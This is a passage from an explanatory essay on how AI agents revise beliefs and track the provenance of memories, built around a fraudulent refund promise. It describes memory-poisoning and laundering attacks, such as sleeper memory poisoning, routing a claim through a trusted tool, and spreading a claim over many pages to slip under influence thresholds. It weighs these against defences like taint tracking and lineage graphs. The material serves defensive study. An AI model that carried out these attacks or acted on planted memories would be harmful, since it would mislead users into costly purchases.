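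Singh reports that the defence holds for channels scored at 0.5 or less and fails above about 0.55, which is roughly what the formula gives for two values. With more values, the safe limit should be lower. If the seller's refund could be any of ten percentages, a report scored at 0.2 multiplies the odds by 2.25, so each false report helps the attacker. 22 false reports would then outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.9. An attacker might also be able to lengthen the list, because Nous adds a new value whenever it reads one. A safer design would cap the combined effect of a whole channel, as EB-MAS limits what a single root can contribute.

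The cap also penalises honest sources. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. A cap that blocks a seller's fake reviews on a forum will also block a customer's post there warning that the seller has gone bankrupt.

Singh supplied a correct provenance score for every source in these tests. A real agent would have to work out the scores itself, which involves the circularity of judging sources by their claims.

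An attacker can also get round the cap by sending the claim through something the agent trusts. Suppose the agent uses a price-comparison tool with a high provenance score, and the tool copies refund terms from sellers' own listings. A seller's refund promise then gets the tool's score. In Singh's test, this laundering raised the attack's success rate from 0% back to 100%. The rate returned to 0% only when the laundered claim kept the low score of its original source. Engineers call this taint tracking, because the data stays marked as untrusted wherever it goes. Singh considers it a requirement of the defence, and harder than the probability update, but doesn't implement it. The simulation that produced the 0% was given the claim's origin in advance.

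### Giving up a belief and getting it back

Suppose the agent stored the refund promise and then learns that the page is a fraud. It has to contract its beliefs by p, and AGM contraction obeys the Recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K÷x)+x

If an agent gives up x and later adds x again, it regains everything it believed before. This is reasonable for a person who thinks she has lost a dollar and then finds it in her pocket. It gives bad results when the agent gave up x because the source of x was worthless.

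The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (a) and a daughter (b), then learns from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel. The reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, which means contracting by a ∨ b, and so loses both a and b. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By Recovery, the beliefs in a son and a daughter both return, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

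The beliefs that she had a son and a daughter return because of conditionals that were never removed. Anyone who believes a is also committed to (a ∨ b) → a, "if she had a child, she had a son". This conditional doesn't help imply that she had a child, so every remainder keeps it. When a ∨ b returns, the two together imply a again. A similar conditional restores b, the belief that she had a daughter.

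A dishonest seller could exploit Recovery. The agent once believed in the 90% refund, so it also believed that if this seller refunds anything, it refunds 90%. After the page is exposed, the agent gives up the belief that the seller refunds anything. The seller then refunds one customer £5, and a bank record proves it. If the agent obeys Recovery, accepting this record makes it believe in the 90% refund again.

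Recovery is surprisingly hard to remove from the theory while keeping belief sets. One natural replacement, core-retainment, requires only that any belief the agent drops helped in some way to imply x, but for belief sets this entails Recovery. Another method, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery by dropping more beliefs. However, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up one forces the agent to give up the other, in at least one direction. A scholar might be unable to stop believing that her car is outside without also doubting that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The encyclopedia describes the search for a plausible alternative as still open, and Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has won wide acceptance.

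With a belief base, the problem mostly disappears. The reader's base contains a and b but not the conditional, which only follows from a. Contracting by a ∨ b removes both sentences, and the conditional goes too because nothing supports it any more. When the reader adds a ∨ b again, she believes that Cleopatra had a child but has no view on whether it was a son. This works only if the agent hasn't stored its conclusions as separate beliefs.

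### Removing conclusions that have lost their support

Computer scientists had a method for this several years before the AGM model. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores each belief as a node marked IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted), along with justifications that record which other beliefs support it. When a belief goes OUT, the system follows the justifications and marks OUT every conclusion that has no other support.

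In the refund example, the agent could store these nodes:

| Node | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller's page promises a 90% refund | The agent read it |
| 2 | The page is trustworthy | An assumption |
| 3 | The seller will refund 90% | Nodes 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The fare is £100 | The payment form |
| 5 | The ticket costs £10 in the end | Nodes 3 and 4 |

When the agent learns of the fraud, it marks node 2 OUT. Nodes 3 and 5 then go OUT automatically, while nodes 1 and 4 stay IN because the page does make the promise and the fare is £100. If the regulator had separately confirmed the refund, node 3 would have a second justification and would stay IN. The later proof of a £5 refund would not bring any node back IN, because no justification leads from it to node 3.

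The same records help an agent find the cause of a contradiction. Suppose a payment fails at step nine because the agent believed something false that it read at step four. Undoing the latest steps first would throw away five steps of possibly good work. Doyle's system instead traces the contradiction back through its justifications and withdraws only the assumptions responsible. Almeida and Casals describe this method as one of the system's lasting innovations.

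Johan de Kleer's version, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. "The ticket costs £10" might have one set that includes "the page is trustworthy" and another that includes "the regulator is right". The agent can then compare what it would believe with and without the page, without working everything out again. This is useful when a page is merely suspicious, because the agent can see which beliefs depend on the page before deciding whether to keep it.

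These systems need a justification for each belief when they form it. A program that applies explicit rules can easily record one, but a language model reads thousands of words and writes a paragraph without recording which sentences the paragraph depended on.

### A summary that outlives its page

Agents working on long tasks regularly condense their notes to save space, and this can break the link between a conclusion and its source. An agent planning a trip to Lisbon, for example, might keep a conclusion about the trip but drop the record of where it came from.

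1. On Monday it reads the fare, the baggage rules and the refund promise on three separate pages, and saves a note on each with its source.
2. On Tuesday it condenses the notes into one line, "Best option: this seller, about £10 after refund, bag included", and deletes the originals.
3. On Friday the regulator warns that the refund page is fraudulent. The agent searches its memory for notes from that page, finds none, and buys the ticket because of the summary.

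Deleting the page's notes was the right response, but it came three days too late. The summary may also harm the agent's judgement of new evidence. If a travel blog repeats the promise, the agent might count the blog and its own memory as independent evidence, although both come from the same page. Its probability for the refund would then rise from 0.27 to 0.87. Li and colleagues describe this loop, in which an agent stores an early error and later mistakes it for corroboration.

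The summary also left out the agent's uncertainty. On Monday the refund was a promise with a probability of 0.27, but by Tuesday it was counted in the price. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from one team at Notre Dame, warns that later steps may treat a tentative result as a fact if an earlier step passes it on without its uncertainty. It also argues that a score alone isn't enough, because a later step needs the alternative answers in order to switch to one. The paper's method passes on a set of candidate answers with a weight for each, and it was the most accurate in all eight of the paper's comparisons. For the trip, the summary could give both prices, £10 if the refund arrives and £100 if it doesn't.

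A better record would attach sources to each part of the summary. On Friday, the agent would find that "£10" depended on the fraudulent page while "bag included" didn't, so it could correct one without losing the other. With only one list of three sources for the whole line, it couldn't tell which part was wrong. It could still rebuild the summary from the two good notes if it had kept them. Storing old notes costs little compared with a wasted £100, so agents should probably archive them instead of deleting them.

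### Memories planted for later

An attacker can target an assistant's memory from the start. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning in the preprint *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker prepares a document, web page or code repository that leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, such as "the user prefers to book with this seller". Nothing else has to happen in that conversation. Weeks later, when the user asks for a flight, the assistant retrieves the memory and recommends that seller. By then the original source is no longer in the context, where the assistant or the user might have become suspicious of it.

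The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, later retrieves it, and then uses it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, assistants saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures cover only the first step, but they suggest that recent models apply almost no acceptance check when they save a memory.

A provenance cap would help here, because a web page is a poor source for a user's preferences. A simple rule would store a preference only if it came from the user's own messages. To apply this rule, the program has to keep a record that the sentence came from a page, even after the model has reworded it.

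### Following a claim through rewording

Lineage tracking is meant to preserve that knowledge. In the preprint *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) give each memory a digital signature that identifies who or what wrote it. The system also keeps a graph of which earlier memories influenced each new one, and how strongly. If an entry comes from an untrusted source, the system also treats as untrusted every later entry that traces back to it through strong links. The agent can still read those entries, but it can't use them to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

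In a controlled test with three kinds of memory attack, this was the only one of three configurations that stopped all of them. The test fixed the system's behaviour in advance to isolate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how well a live model would estimate influence. That estimate is the weak point, because a low score can hide where a claim came from. For example, if the system only counts links of 0.5 or more, it might rate the refund page's influence on Monday's note at 0.9 but that note's influence on Tuesday's summary at 0.4. It would then fail to connect the summary to the page, and the summary would look clean. An attacker could try to cause this by spreading a claim over many pages, each with a small influence.

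A signature doesn't help with this, because it shows who wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true. The seller could sign the refund promise even if it were false. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) makes the same point about signed evidence in general.

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), works after a run has finished, tracing which sources influenced the agent's actions. It follows content through tool calls and into and out of storage, and also looks for influence that leaves no trace in the text. For instance, the refund promise might make the agent stop comparing prices without ever appearing in its notes. In 400 scenarios that the researchers built themselves, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real connections between a source and a later action, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared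 with 0.522 for an earlier method. That is good enough for an investigation, but an audit after the run can't stop a payment, and NeuroTaint would miss about one connection in fifteen.

With such a graph, a developer can extend withdrawal beyond stored beliefs to tool calls. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that when a tool call contains a value taken from an untrusted page, the system should do more than block the call. It should also identify the page, remove the value, ask for confirmation, and keep the same material out of memory. Otherwise the agent may try again later with a value it has copied into its notes.

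### Delay, refused truths and fallbacks

Keeping records takes very little time. Ouyang and Hou report less than a millisecond per operation, and Cochinescu's whole layer added about 0.08 milliseconds to a 24-turn conversation. Forming a judgement takes more computing. Cochinescu's system asked the model for eight extra answers to estimate its confidence in each new fact. Quarantining a claim can also delay the agent, which can't act on the claim until the check finishes. In the meantime, for example, a fare may go up. Li and colleagues say they have yet to measure the overhead of verification.

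Stricter checks also reject more true claims. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by screening a vision model's answers to 1,013 requests designed to draw out deception, along with harmless cases. At one setting, the screen let through 6.7% of the deceptive cases and blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it let through 1.8% of the deceptive cases but blocked 18.7% of the harmless ones.

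The better choice depends on how common deception is. Suppose the same rates applied to claims on web pages, and one claim in a hundred was deceptive. Of 10,000 claims, the looser setting would pass about 7 deceptive ones and block 293 honest ones. The stricter setting would pass 2 and block 1,855. It would block more than 300 additional honest claims for each additional deception it caught. If a deception costs the user £100, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if blocking an honest claim costs less than about 32p. An agent could reasonably use the looser setting when it gathers information and the stricter one just before it pays.

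When an agent refuses a claim, it keeps its earlier belief, which may be worse. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B when it rejected inconsistent search results. Alqithami's preprint shows a similar limit for a group of agents that exchange arguments. The software lets an agent change its answer only if a message contains evidence that passes a check, so agreement among the other agents isn't enough. This protects an answer from peer pressure equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

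On 200 scientific claims, agents with this rule were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% without it. With the rule, 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents given clean retrieved evidence but no rule were right 61.5% of the time, so better search would have improved accuracy more than the rule did.

An agent that doesn't accept the refund promise therefore needs a sensible next step. If a rival sells the same seat for £80, the agent can buy that ticket, and the refusal costs little even if the refund was real. If this is the only seller with seats left, the agent can keep its old belief that ordinary sellers pay no refunds, but its user still has no ticket to Lisbon. It should then report the £100 fare, explain that it couldn't confirm the refund, and let the user decide.
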